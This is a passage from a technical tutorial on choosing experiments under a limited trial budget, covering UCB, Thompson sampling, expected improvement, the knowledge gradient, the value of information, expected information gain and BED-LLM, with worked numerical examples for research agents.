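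With 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives a $\kappa$ of 4.4 in the first trial and 6.9 in the thousandth. Srinivas and colleagues ran simulations of this size and found that dividing $\kappa^2$ by five improved the results. That lowers $\kappa$ to between 2.0 and 3.1.

Practitioners have good reasons to use smaller values of $\kappa$ than the proof requires. The proof adds up the failure probabilities of all candidates as if the failures never overlapped, although similar candidates tend to have similar errors. It also has to cover an unlimited number of trials, which is why $\kappa$ rises over time. An agent with a fixed budget has reason to lower $\kappa$ over time instead, since information is worth less when few trials remain to use it.

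For a short budget, the guarantee is also too weak to be worth keeping. With 1,000 unrelated candidates, $\delta = 0.1$ and noise half as large as the prior standard deviation, the bound on average regret after nine trials is 10.6 prior standard deviations per trial. Choosing at random would give an average regret of about 3.2.

Srinivas and colleagues also prove a bound for functions that are smooth enough for the kernel but are not draws from the Gaussian process. At the same noise level and $\delta$, this bound would require a $\kappa$ above 200 in the ninth trial. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that regret grows more slowly with the number of trials than earlier bounds implied, but it doesn't give the constants, which matter most when trials are few. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits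 with Constant Exploration* (2026) analyses a fixed $\kappa$ for scores that drift over time. Its bound includes terms that grow in proportion to the number of trials, which is less of a drawback when the budget is short.

Setting $\kappa$ too high can waste most of a trial budget. De Ath and colleagues used the theoretical schedule, in which $\kappa$ also increases with the number of settings. On one function with ten settings, UCB had a median shortfall of 14.5 after 250 trials, compared with 15.1 for evenly spread trials and 7.2 for EI. A smaller $\kappa$ might have done better, but De Ath and colleagues see no practical way to choose it in advance for a new problem.

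### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling draws a random score for each candidate from the surrogate and runs the candidate with the highest score, so each candidate's chance of selection is the probability the surrogate assigns to it being the best. If the agent draws scores for A, B and C separately, A scores highest about half the time, and B and C about a quarter of the time each. If the agent also includes the incumbent, whose score is always 70, the incumbent beats all three in about 7% of draws. The agent should leave the incumbent out because its score is already known.

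With only one trial left, Thompson sampling would gain 1.22 points on average in this example, compared with 1.58 for EI. It often picks A, which is probably the best of the three but can't improve much on the incumbent. Its randomness is more useful when the agent runs several trials at once. Four draws will often select different candidates, whereas EI and UCB select the same candidate all four times unless the agent modifies them.

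When Thompson sampling uses a Gaussian process as the surrogate, the agent has to draw all the scores jointly, so that the scores of related candidates rise and fall together. *On Improved Regret Bounds In Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Noise* (2024) proves regret bounds for Thompson sampling as well as UCB.

### What is proved about expected improvement

EI has no $\kappa$ to choose, but its guarantees are weaker. *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007) proves that the method converges when the scores follow a Gaussian process with a known kernel. It also reports a serious gap in an earlier, more general proof by Mockus.

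Bull added convergence rates for noise-free results. For reasonably smooth functions of $d$ settings, the worst-case simple regret after $n$ trials falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/d}$. At that rate, halving the regret takes eight times as many trials with three settings, and 1,024 times as many with ten. If the agent also chooses at random in a fixed share of trials, the rate comes close to the best that any policy can achieve. However, an agent that spreads its trials evenly and ignores the results achieves that best rate. In practice any good adaptive policy would beat it, so Bull doubts that worst-case rates are enough to measure performance.

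These proofs assume a fixed prior. In practice an agent usually re-estimates the prior from its results, and Bull proves that EI may then never find the optimum of some ordinary functions. In Bull's counterexample, the function is flat over whole intervals, which has zero probability under a Gaussian process prior. The standard estimate of the prior's scale shrinks as trials accumulate, and so does the surrogate's uncertainty. The agent becomes too sure about regions it hasn't tested and doesn't look there. Either a scale estimate that doesn't shrink or occasional random trials solves the problem.

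In *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the first bounds on cumulative regret for unmodified EI with noisy results. For very smooth functions, ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on regret per trial after $n$ trials falls as $n^{-1/4}$ for EI and $n^{-1/2}$ for UCB. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many trials with EI and four times as many with UCB. These are upper limits, so they don't show that EI performs worse.

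### Which candidate is the best so far?

Probability of improvement and EI both need the incumbent's score, and noise makes that score uncertain. Suppose five tested candidates all have a true score of 70 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3. If the agent runs each once, the highest result will average about 73.5. With 73.5 as the score to beat, A's EI falls from 1.08 to 0.002 and C's from 1.58 to 0.75. The agent would then pass over A's likely small gain because one earlier trial was lucky. The retrained copy of Qwen3.8-27B, whose lead on six tasks vanished on the full set, could have misled an agent in this way.

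Wang, Wang and colleagues compare three definitions of the incumbent's score:

- the best result observed
- the best predicted mean among the tested candidates
- the best predicted mean among all candidates, tested or not

Their regret bounds hold for both definitions that use predicted means. They don't cover an agent that uses the best observed result, because a result can by chance be better than anything achievable. In simulations, the three definitions performed about equally well when noise was very low. The researchers recommend the best predicted mean among tested candidates for most purposes, since finding the best predicted mean over the whole search space requires a separate search. They consider the best observed result acceptable if noise is low and the agent only needs one good final answer.

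Another approach is to change the formula. *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposes a version of EI that is corrected for noise and can outperform the original on noisy test functions. Even with a sensible incumbent, EI does a poor job of dividing repeated noisy trials among a few candidates, as *Improving the Expected Improvement Algorithm* shows and a later section explains.

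### When expected improvement rounds to zero

EI is always positive for an uncertain candidate, but it can be so small that standard floating-point arithmetic rounds it to zero. This happens, for example, when a candidate has a predicted score of 50 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the incumbent's score is 70, which puts the prediction 40 standard deviations below the incumbent.

That does little harm if the agent is scoring a short list, because such a candidate wouldn't be chosen anyway. It matters when the candidates are combinations of continuous settings, because the software then usually looks for the maximum EI by starting from several random points and moving uphill. If EI is zero all around a starting point, there is no uphill direction, and the search becomes little better than random guessing. This happens more often as the incumbent improves and the surrogate's uncertainty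 shrinks.

Ament, Daulton and colleagues (2023) solve this in *Unexpected Improvements to Expected Improvement for Bayesian Optimization* by computing the logarithm of EI directly. When $z$ is far below zero,

$$\ln \mathrm{EI} \approx -\frac{z^2}{2} - 2\ln|z| - \frac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi) + \ln s.$$

For the candidate above this is about −809, which a computer handles easily. The logarithm ranks candidates in the same order as EI, so in principle the agent makes the same choices, but the search for the maximum works much better in practice. On a simple bowl-shaped function with ten settings, ordinary EI stalled after about 75 trials, while the logarithmic version, LogEI, kept improving.

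LogEI helps most when good scores are confined to a small part of the search space. Ament and colleagues found no significant difference on two other problems with about 100 settings each, one of which was planning a rover's path. They still recommend replacing EI with LogEI everywhere, since it adds little computation. LogEI will seldom make a difference for an agent with a budget of nine trials, because the problem it fixes tends to appear later in a search.

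### When the surrogate is wrong

All of these rules depend on the surrogate's numbers. As the previous section showed, UCB with a $\kappa$ of 2 switches from C to A if the surrogate understates every standard deviation by a factor of four. EI makes the same switch, because its values for A, B and C become 1.00, 0.08 and 0.02. Probability of improvement still selects A, now with a score close to 1, and Thompson sampling runs A about 97% of the time. Comparing the rules would not reveal the error, because they all favor A.

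Maximising the score more accurately doesn't help when the surrogate is poor. Ament and colleagues suspect that a poor surrogate is why LogEI failed to beat EI on the rover problem. Random trials give some protection, because the agent chooses them without consulting the surrogate, but they use up part of a limited budget. If one trial in ten is random, an agent with nine trials will make about one random choice, and if the list of candidates is long, that choice will probably be a poor one.

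### The case for greedy choice

A greedy agent runs the candidate with the highest predicted mean and ignores uncertainty, which is equivalent to UCB with $\kappa = 0$. It can get stuck on a moderately good candidate and others similar to it, but greedy selection has done surprisingly well in tests.

De Ath and colleagues compared nine methods on ten test functions with one to ten settings, using 250 trials per run and 51 runs per function. Probability of improvement, EI and UCB never had the best median result. Greedy choice was competitive on most functions with many settings. The most consistent methods chose greedily 90% of the time and randomly the rest of the time.

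Their explanation is that a surrogate fitted to few results over many settings is inaccurate. The candidate it ranks highest keeps changing as results come in, so a greedy agent explores by accident. With fewer settings the surrogate is more stable, and the agent can get stuck. On one function with two settings and many local peaks, greedy choice had a median shortfall of 0.41, while EI's was below 0.00001. On another function, with a broad second-best optimum and a narrow best one, greedy choice, EI and UCB all typically missed the best one, and evenly spread trials did better than any of the three.

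A varied list of candidates should help a greedy agent in a similar way. If results are free of noise, the agent has no reason to repeat a trial, so in the example it would run A, then B, then C, and three trials would cover every candidate. On a longer list, its second choice may be very different from its first. Greedy choice is riskier when the top candidates are near copies of one idea, such as a series of larger data sets in the same faulty format.

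The choice between greedy selection and UCB also depends on the budget, because exploration helps only if enough trials remain to use what it reveals. *Regime-Conditioned Evaluation in Multi-Context Bayesian Optimization* (Thomas, 2026) compared the two on series of related problems, where the agent can carry knowledge from one problem to the next. On data about how cancer cells respond to drugs, greedy selection found the best candidate 5 percentage points more often than UCB when the agent could test 32% of the candidates, but UCB led by 3.5 points when it could test 64%. The ranking also reversed in tests on tuning machine-learning models, where greedy selection did best with 20 trials and worst with 100.

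Good prior knowledge also favours greedy choice. On a chemical-reaction benchmark, an agent whose surrogate used chemical similarity found the best reaction in 48% of cases with greedy choice and 39% with UCB. When the agent knew only what it had learned from earlier problems, the rates were 21% with greedy choice and 31% with UCB. UCB also did better when measurement noise was added, by 8.3% to 5.6%. Noisy results can therefore hurt a greedy agent by making its predictions worse, even though unstable predictions can help it by making it explore.

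Thomas combines budget and prior knowledge in a simple score:

$$\frac{\text{trials}}{\text{candidates}} \times (1 - \rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the initial predictions and the true results. Thomas suggests greedy choice when the score is below 0.10, and UCB otherwise. In the nuclease campaign, an agent can measure 1.9% of the designs, so the score would favour greedy choice even if its initial predictions were useless.

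The score is a rough guide at best. It identified the better approach in 75% of Thomas's 79 original conditions and 67.5% of 40 new ones, short of the 90% target. It was also wrong in the chemical-similarity case, where greedy choice had its largest lead.

Many research agents may be greedy even if they were not designed to be. If an agent has only a language model's point forecasts and a single error estimate for all of them, probability of improvement, EI and UCB all rank the candidates by predicted mean, whatever the value of $\kappa$.

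## What a trial is worth to the final choice

The rules in the last section score a candidate by how good it might turn out to be. Decision theory offers another measure, which is how much a trial's result would improve the choice the agent makes after seeing it. Let $a$ stand for any option the agent could finally choose, $u(a)$ for how well that option would do, and $y$ for the result of the trial. The value of information is

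$$\mathrm{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_y\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid y]\Bigr] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)].$$

The first term is the value the agent expects from its final choice if it sees the trial's result before choosing, averaged over the possible results. The second is the value it expects if it chooses now. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, credit Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s with laying the groundwork for this idea, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) with applying it to choosing the best of several uncertain options.

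Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* gives an example with two horses that are equally likely to win a race. A bet on either pays $1 if that horse wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, so each bet loses 50 cents on average and the best choice is not to bet. But rain and sunshine are equally likely, and one horse has a 3/4 chance of winning in rain while the other has a 3/4 chance in sunshine. After an accurate forecast, a bet on the right horse gains 25 cents on average, so the forecast is worth 25 cents.

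If the agent would choose the same option after every possible result, the trial has no value in this sense, even if its result would be surprising. (Lindley's measure, which counts any reduction in uncertainty, can still rate such a trial highly. The next section takes it up.)

### Can free information do harm?

The philosopher and statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that the value of free information is never negative. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

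Let $a^*$ be the option that looks best now. The agent can still choose $a^*$ after any result, so choosing again after the trial is at least as good, by the agent's updated beliefs, as sticking with $a^*$. Averaged over all possible results, sticking with $a^*$ is worth exactly what the agent expects from it today. So the first term in the definition is at least as large as the second, and it is strictly larger unless $a^*$ remains best after every result.

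"Free" is a strong condition here. Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that it rules out spending time or giving up other opportunities, as well as spending money. A new trial is seldom free for an agent with a limited budget, because it displaces another trial. Reading old records comes much closer to being free. Good argued that consulting a record is an observation, so the theorem also favors using evidence one already has. This gives a research agent a reason to read the logs of a failed training run before starting another.

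The proof also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, that looking does not affect how well the options do, and that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that the last assumption is unreasonable, and that an agent with doubts about its own updating may be right to refuse free information. In the horse race, an agent that misreads the forecast and backs the wrong horse loses $1.25 on average, so if the chance of this is above one in six, the agent does better not to listen. A research agent can also misread its own results, as Grok 4.5 did because of bugs in its code.

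Ahmed and Salow construct a stranger exception. A clock has one hand and 60 unmarked positions, and a quick look narrows the hand's position to three neighboring ones. If the hand is at 53, these are 52, 53 and 54. Two of them are even, so the agent now thinks an even number is 67% likely, pays 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even, and loses. The same happens with odd and even reversed when the hand is at an even position, so an agent that looks first always loses 60 cents. The example works only if the agent can't tell exactly what evidence it has received, since otherwise it could infer the middle position. Philosophers dispute whether evidence can be like that, and a research agent that reads its results as numbers in a log will rarely have this problem.

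*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that, under plausible decision rules, Good's theorem does not carry over to agents whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. The calculations below use single probabilities, so this further exception does not affect them.

### The knowledge gradient

Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik turned the value of information into an acquisition function in 2008. A candidate's knowledge gradient (KG) is the value of trying it once more if the agent makes its final choice immediately after that trial.

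Suppose the agent's beliefs about the candidates are normal and independent, with means $\mu_x$ and standard deviations $s_x$, and the noise in a trial has standard deviation $\sigma$. A trial of $x$ will move the agent's prediction for $x$ up or down. Before the trial, the new prediction follows a normal distribution centered on the old one, with standard deviation

$$\tilde{s}_x = \frac{s_x^2}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

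This equals $s_x$ when there is no noise, because the trial reveals the true score, and it is small when there is a lot of noise, because the result gives the agent little reason to change its prediction.

Now let $m$ be the highest prediction among all the other options, including the incumbent, and let $\Delta = |\mu_x - m|$. If $x$ is behind, the trial changes the choice only when the prediction for $x$ rises by more than $\Delta$, and the agent gains the excess. If $x$ is ahead, the trial changes the choice only when the prediction falls by more than $\Delta$, and by switching the agent avoids a loss equal to the excess. The normal distribution is symmetric, so both cases give the same average:

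$$\mathrm{KG}_x = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\tilde{s}_x u - \Delta,\, 0)\bigr] = \tilde{s}_x\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tilde{s}_x}\right) - \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\tilde{s}_x}\right).$$

This is the same integral as for expected improvement, but with a different score to beat. In the running example, the incumbent has a known score of 70, the predictions for A, B and C are 71, 69 and 66, and their standard deviations are 1, 4 and 8. Without noise, the results are as follows.

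| Candidate | Option to beat | Chance that the choice changes | Average gain if it does | KG | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Incumbent, 70 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.08 | 1.08 |
| B | A, 71 | 31% | 2.56 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| C | A, 71 | 27% | 4.87 | 1.30 | 1.58 |

Both rules select C, but a test of A is worth 1.08 points under EI and only 0.08 under KG. Under KG, the agent may adopt a candidate it has never tested. It would adopt A today and expect 71, so testing A helps only in the 16% of cases where A turns out worse than the incumbent. Under EI, the agent must recommend something it has tested. Without a trial it is left with the incumbent's 70, so the one point by which A is expected to beat the incumbent counts toward the value of testing A and accounts for the whole difference between the two values.

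Reyes and Powell (2020) observe in *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* that scientists often run the experiment they think most likely to succeed. In this example, that experiment is A, which has by far the lowest value of information.

By definition, KG is the best possible rule when one trial remains. Wang and Powell add that it is also the best for any number of trials if there are only two options. With more options and more trials it can be suboptimal, because it scores each trial as if it were the last.

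### Trials that inform other choices

KG can also include what the agent learns about one candidate from testing another. Suppose each point by which B beats its prediction raises the prediction for C by 1.5 points. If B scores above 75, the new prediction for C is higher than B's score, and the agent adopts C without testing it. This possibility raises B's KG from 0.79 to 0.85. The increase is small because B has only about a 7% chance of scoring that high.

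The effect matters more when the agent could never adopt the thing it tests. Suppose the result of a pilot version of C would change the prediction for C by an amount with a standard deviation of 6. The pilot is useless as a final product, so its EI is zero. But its KG is 0.68, about half that of a full test of C, so the pilot is a better use of the budget than the full test if it uses less than about half as much of it.

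Powell's reading list, *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, describes an application in which the agent must choose a whole route through a network but can measure only single roads, so it can't simply test its favorite route. In *The Knowledge Gradient*, Powell considers the knowledge gradient (KG) best suited to expensive experiments because it uses prior knowledge and has no exploration setting to tune. Powell co-invented the method, but simulations by Wang and Powell give the claim some support. KG matched or beat the other policies they tested, especially in early trials, though no policy was best on every problem.

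### Does the final choice need a test?

EI's assumption usually fits research better than KG's, because a research claim normally needs a test. In the Prime Intellect study, for example, an agent could not claim a record for a recipe it had not tested. KG's assumption fits better when the output is a decision, such as which setting to use in the next stage of a project, and the surrogate predicts reliably between tested settings.

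Wen and Liu's benchmark applies both assumptions by grading both the designs an agent measures and its predictions for unseen ones. A strategy can do well on one part and fail the other. In a campaign to find catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a Bayesian optimisation method from the original study predicted well enough to pass but found only four of the seven good catalysts required. In a biosensor campaign, a simple rule that didn't use its own measurements found 23 good designs, two more than required, but its predictions scored only 70% of the pass mark. Wen and Liu built a reference strategy for each campaign that passes both parts, so an agent can meet both aims, but it has to plan for both.

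An agent can also use KG for most of its budget and keep enough trials at the end to test its final choice. In the example, the value KG assigns to C includes the possibility that C does worse than expected and the agent adopts A untested. If the agent must test A before adopting it, it also needs enough budget left for that test.

Sometimes the trial results count too, as when an agent experiments on a live service. For this case, Reyes and Powell score a candidate by its predicted result plus the product of its KG and the number of trials left. The agent in the example runs C with six or more trials left, B with three to five, and A with one or two. It explores less as the budget runs out, and nobody has to choose a $\kappa$.

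### When one trial is worth almost nothing

*Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) showed that repeating a trial often does not bring diminishing returns, so a later result can be worth more than an earlier one. Economists had known of this problem in a more general form since a 1984 paper by Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz.

One trial of a new method can be worth nothing to the final choice even when two trials are worth something. Suppose the incumbent method is known to solve 50% of pass/fail tasks, and the agent's belief about a new method is equivalent to having seen two successes in five attempts. One more success would raise the estimate to three in six, or 50%, which only matches the incumbent, and a failure would lower it to 33%. Neither result gives the agent a reason to switch, so a single trial is worth nothing. Two successes in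 a row would raise the estimate to four in seven, or 57%. This has a 20% chance of happening, so two trials together raise the expected final success rate by 1.4 percentage points.

With normal noise, a single trial always has some value because an extreme result could change the choice, but that value can be close to zero. Suppose the noise in the running example has a standard deviation of 20 points, which is about right for a success rate measured on six pass/fail tasks. To value $n$ trials of one candidate, the agent replaces $\sigma^2$ with $\sigma^2/n$ in the formula for $\tilde{s}_x$. For one trial of B, $\tilde{s}_x$ is 0.78, but B's prediction would have to rise by 2 points to overtake A's. For 25 trials, $\tilde{s}_x$ is 2.83.

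| Trials of B | Total value | Value per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.087 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 25 | 0.40 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.006 |

The second trial adds about ten times as much value as the first, and the fifth adds the most. After that, each trial adds less than the one before, and the total approaches the noise-free value of 0.79. A graph of total value against the number of trials is shaped like a stretched S.

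Whether returns diminish depends partly on how information is measured. Whitmeyer's *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that they always do under another natural measure of the amount of information. However, an agent with a limited trial budget has to measure information by the number of trials. Bikhchandani and Mamer's *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss* (2013) looks for conditions that restore diminishing returns, and argues that any such result has to restrict the kind of decision the agent faces.

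KG's performance guarantee also depends on diminishing returns. Wang and Powell prove that KG achieves at least 63% of the best possible policy's value if returns diminish across all combinations of trials. They score each way of dividing up the trials by its value before any results are in, which is not the usual way to score a policy. With noise of 20 points, returns do not diminish across all combinations, so the guarantee does not apply.

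### Pricing trials in blocks

Suppose a trial is justified only if it is worth more than 0.08 points of final score to the agent. With noise of 20 points, one trial of C is worth 0.057 points, one of B is worth 0.0013, and one of A is worth zero to about 90 decimal places. An agent that evaluates trials one at a time would therefore run none, even though three trials of C would together be worth 0.31 points, more than the 0.24 needed to justify them.

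Frazier and Powell's remedy is to price trials in blocks. For each candidate, the agent finds the number of repeats $k$ that gives the highest average value per trial,

$$\max_k \frac{\mathrm{KG}_x(k)}{k},$$

where $\mathrm{KG}_x(k)$ is the value of $k$ trials of $x$ and $k$ can be no larger than the number of trials left. It then picks the candidate with the highest average. For B the best block is ten trials, at 0.020 each. For C it is three, at 0.105 each, so the agent runs C. It doesn't have to commit to all three. After each result it recalculates, and if C's first score is terrible it can stop there.

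Reyes and Powell suggest a quick check for whether this correction is necessary: comparing the value of one trial with the value of two. They treat a higher value for two as the warning sign, but Wang and Powell prove that more trials can never lower the total, so the useful comparison is the average value per trial. For B, this average rises from 0.0013 to 0.007, so a single-trial score would badly mislead the agent.

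*Free Information Acquisition* (2023) studies people who can buy information before making a decision. It finds that a small amount of evidence that would never change their choice alone becomes valuable if they know more is coming, because the two together might change it. A weak first trial can therefore be worth running, but only if the agent has enough budget to follow it up.

### Underpowered experiments

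An experiment is underpowered if it is too small or too noisy to detect the effect being tested. By the figures above, a budget spread over many such experiments can be worth much less than the same budget spent on a few good ones. Frazier and Powell found that with many identical options it is often better to ignore some of them. Suppose an agent has 50 trials and 50 unrelated ideas, all with the same predicted score and a standard deviation of 4, and the noise is again 20 points. Trying every idea once and adopting the one with the best result gains 1.8 points on average over picking one blindly. Trying only ten of the ideas, five times each, gains 2.5.

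This goes against the instinct to give every idea a chance. It also assumes that the agent cannot tell the ideas apart beforehand and fixes its plan in advance. An agent that drops weak ideas as results come in can do better than either plan, as a later section explains. Underpowered experiments, which have been found in tests of AI agents, are also discussed later.

Halving the standard deviation of the noise has the same effect as running four times as many trials, and raises the value of one trial of B from 0.0013 to 0.061. An agent that can reduce noise by comparing two recipes on the same random seed, or by scoring them on 24 tasks instead of six, should usually do so before starting another training run.

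### When no further trial is worth running

The value of information also helps an agent decide when to stop. A further trial is worth running if it, or a block of trials that starts with it and that the budget allows, is worth more than it costs. In the noise-free example, if each trial costs the equivalent of 0.5 points, the agent should still test B or C but not A. If each trial costs 2 points, none of the three is worth testing by itself, and the agent should adopt A untested if allowed. Trials are free if they are already paid for and the agent can't use the money for anything else, and by Good's theorem it then has no reason to leave them unused. The section on planning several trials ahead covers costs and stopping in more detail.

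Before each trial, an agent can identify which results would change its final choice and estimate how likely they are. If no plausible result would change the choice, the trial isn't worth running, unless a claim requires that test or the trial starts a block of trials that together could change the choice.

An overconfident surrogate makes the agent stop too early. If every standard deviation in the noise-free example is a quarter of what it should be, the KG of C falls from 1.30 to 0.004 and that of B from 0.79 to 0.008. The agent would then adopt A at once for almost any trial cost.

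## Choosing experiments for what they teach

An agent can also value a trial by how much it expects to learn from it, whether or not the result changes a decision. Lindley introduced this measure in 1956, and it is now called expected information gain (EIG).

Let $\theta$ be whatever the agent wants to learn, such as a candidate's true score or which of several explanations is right. Entropy measures how uncertain the agent is about it:

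$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta) \ln p(\theta).$$

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and highest when all possibilities are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The EIG of a trial with result $y$ is

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_y\bigl[H(\theta \mid y)\bigr] = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(y \mid \theta)\bigr].$$

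The first form is the uncertainty about $\theta$ before the trial minus the average uncertainty after it. The second is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain because of noise if the agent already knew $\theta$. The two are equal because both come to $H(\theta) + H(y) - H(\theta, y)$, where $H(\theta, y)$ is the entropy of the pair.

### Two explanations, two experiments

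Suppose a retrained model keeps scoring badly, as in the Terminal-Bench run. The agent thinks the cause is equally likely to be too little data or the wrong data format. It can run only one of two experiments, and it estimates each one's chance of raising the score.

| Experiment | If there is too little data | If the format is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Larger data set, old format | 50% | 10% |
| Same data, new format | 10% | 90% |

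A new format has a 50% chance of raising the score, so the result has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the agent knew the right explanation, the result's entropy would be 0.33 nats, so the EIG is 0.37 nats. The first form gives the same answer, because either result leaves the agent 90% sure of one explanation and lowers the entropy of its beliefs about the explanations from 0.69 to 0.33 nats.

For the larger data set, the second form gives 0.61 − 0.51 = 0.10 nats, so the format test is expected to yield 3.6 times as much information. The larger data set would most likely produce another bad score, which would raise the agent's belief in a format problem only from 50% to 64%.

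### Why information gain is costly to estimate

EIG takes a few lines of arithmetic when there are two explanations and two possible results, and it is also easy to compute when beliefs and noise are both normally distributed. In most other cases the agent has to estimate it by simulation. The agent draws a value of $\theta$, draws a result, and compares how probable that result was given $\theta$ with how probable it was overall. The overall probability is an average over the possible values of $\theta$, so each simulated result needs a second simulation.

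This nesting takes a lot of computing. According to *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019), the error of a nested simulation falls at best with the cube root of the computing time, while that of an ordinary simulation falls with the square root. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much computing instead of four. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods that reduce the computing needed or remove the bias that nesting causes. It also notes that if a trial has only a few possible results, an agent can go through them all instead of running the inner simulation.

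### Learning and deciding come apart

In the running example, the incumbent has a known score of 70, and candidates A, B and C have the predictions below. Now add a candidate D with a predicted score of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and suppose the noise in each trial has a standard deviation of 8. For normal beliefs, a trial's EIG about the candidate's own score is

$$\mathrm{EIG} = \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

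| Candidate | Predicted mean | Standard deviation | EIG (nats) | Knowledge gradient (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| B | 69 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| C | 66 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| D | 40 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.00006 |

The formula doesn't include the predicted means, so D has the highest EIG only because the agent knows least about it. But one trial would have to raise D's prediction by 31 points to change the final choice, and the chance of that is about 1 in 28,000. An agent that always ran the trial with the highest EIG would give D four of its nine trials, C four and B one.

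Those trials would make sense if the agent needed accurate predictions for every candidate, as it partly does in Wen and Liu's benchmark. They could also make sense if D's result helped predict C's score. If the only aim is to recommend a good candidate and the scores are unrelated, the agent wastes almost half its budget.

### Entropy search

EIG depends on what the agent chooses as $\theta$, and Rainforth and colleagues point out that $\theta$ can be almost any quantity. An agent that wants to find the best candidate can therefore let $\theta$ be the identity of that candidate. Philipp Hennig and Christian Schuler developed this idea in 2012 as entropy search.

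In the example, D has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being the best option, so a trial of D gives less than 0.01 nats of information about which option is best. A trial of B gives about 0.05 nats and a trial of C about 0.15 nats, so the agent runs C.

In one variant, $\theta$ is the best achievable score instead of the candidate that achieves it. This simplifies the calculation because the score is a single number even when each candidate combines many settings.

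Entropy search still measures the value of a trial in nats rather than points, so it can use trials to settle questions that barely affect the score. Suppose two candidates both have a predicted score of 71 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The agent is as uncertain as it can be about which is better, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, but picking the wrong one would lower the score by about 0.01 points.

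### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, bring the points back in. Their rule chooses trials to minimise

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Delta^2}{I},$$

where $\Delta$ is the trial's expected regret, meaning how far the candidate is expected to fall short of the best one, and $I$ is the trial's EIG about which candidate is best. The ratio is low when a trial costs little regret for what it teaches, as *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) explains.

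The ratio leads directly to a bound on cumulative regret. Suppose $\Gamma$ never exceeds some number $G$. Then the expected regret of trial $t$ is at most $\sqrt{G I_t}$, and over $n$ trials

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \Delta_t \le \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sqrt{G I_t} \le \sqrt{G\, n \sum_{t=1}^{n} I_t} \le \sqrt{G\, n\, H},$$

where $H$ is the agent's initial entropy about which candidate is best. The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the last holds because the agent can't gain more information about the best candidate than it lacked at the start. Good prior knowledge lowers $H$ and with it the bound.

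In the example, the best option has an expected true score of about 73, because at least one of several uncertain scores usually turns out higher than predicted. The expected regrets are therefore about 2 for A, 4 for B, 7 for C and 33 for D. Running only C gives a ratio of about 330, and running only B gives about the same. But the rule can also choose at random, and running A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time lowers the ratio to about 270. In this mix, A keeps the regret down and C supplies the information, while the rule never runs D.

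This plan makes sense for a live service, where cumulative regret matters, but it suits most research agents less well. In this example, a trial of A does nothing to improve the final choice, yet information-directed sampling would run A more often than C.

The rule does better than plain EIG when some trials mainly reveal where to look. *Learning to Explore Through Information-Directed Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, a 2026 Stanford course report by Zheng, gives a small example with two groups of options. A specialist trial yields 1.11 bits, but only 0.11 of them concern which group is right. A probe yields exactly one bit, all of it about the group, so an agent that maximises total information never probes. The ratio rule selects the probe because its ratio, in Zheng's version, is lower (0.043, against 0.091 for the specialist trial). In larger versions of this problem, maximising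 information and Thompson sampling had 4.5 to 7.4 times as much regret as the ratio rule.

Zheng also tried the rule on real tasks, where nobody can calculate the ratio exactly. The language model Gemini 3.1 Flash estimated the quantities "in bits" instead, which Zheng acknowledges is hard for a language model to do. Using the rule, its programs for graphics chips ran 1.52 times as fast as the originals, compared with 1.30 times for an agent told to maximise information about the task. The second agent, unlike the first, kept no written notes on which strategies worked, so the notes alone may explain the difference.

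### BED-LLM: calculating with a model's answers

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, calculate EIG from a language model's probabilities instead of asking the model for an estimate. They tested the method mainly on 20 Questions, a game in which the player has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing. Each turn has four steps:

1. The model lists possible answers. It then checks each against every earlier reply, and the method drops those that don't fit and treats the rest as equally likely.
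2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question and each remaining possibility, the method reads off the probability that the model assigns to "yes".
4. The method computes the EIG of each question from these probabilities, using the second form of the formula, and asks the question with the highest EIG.

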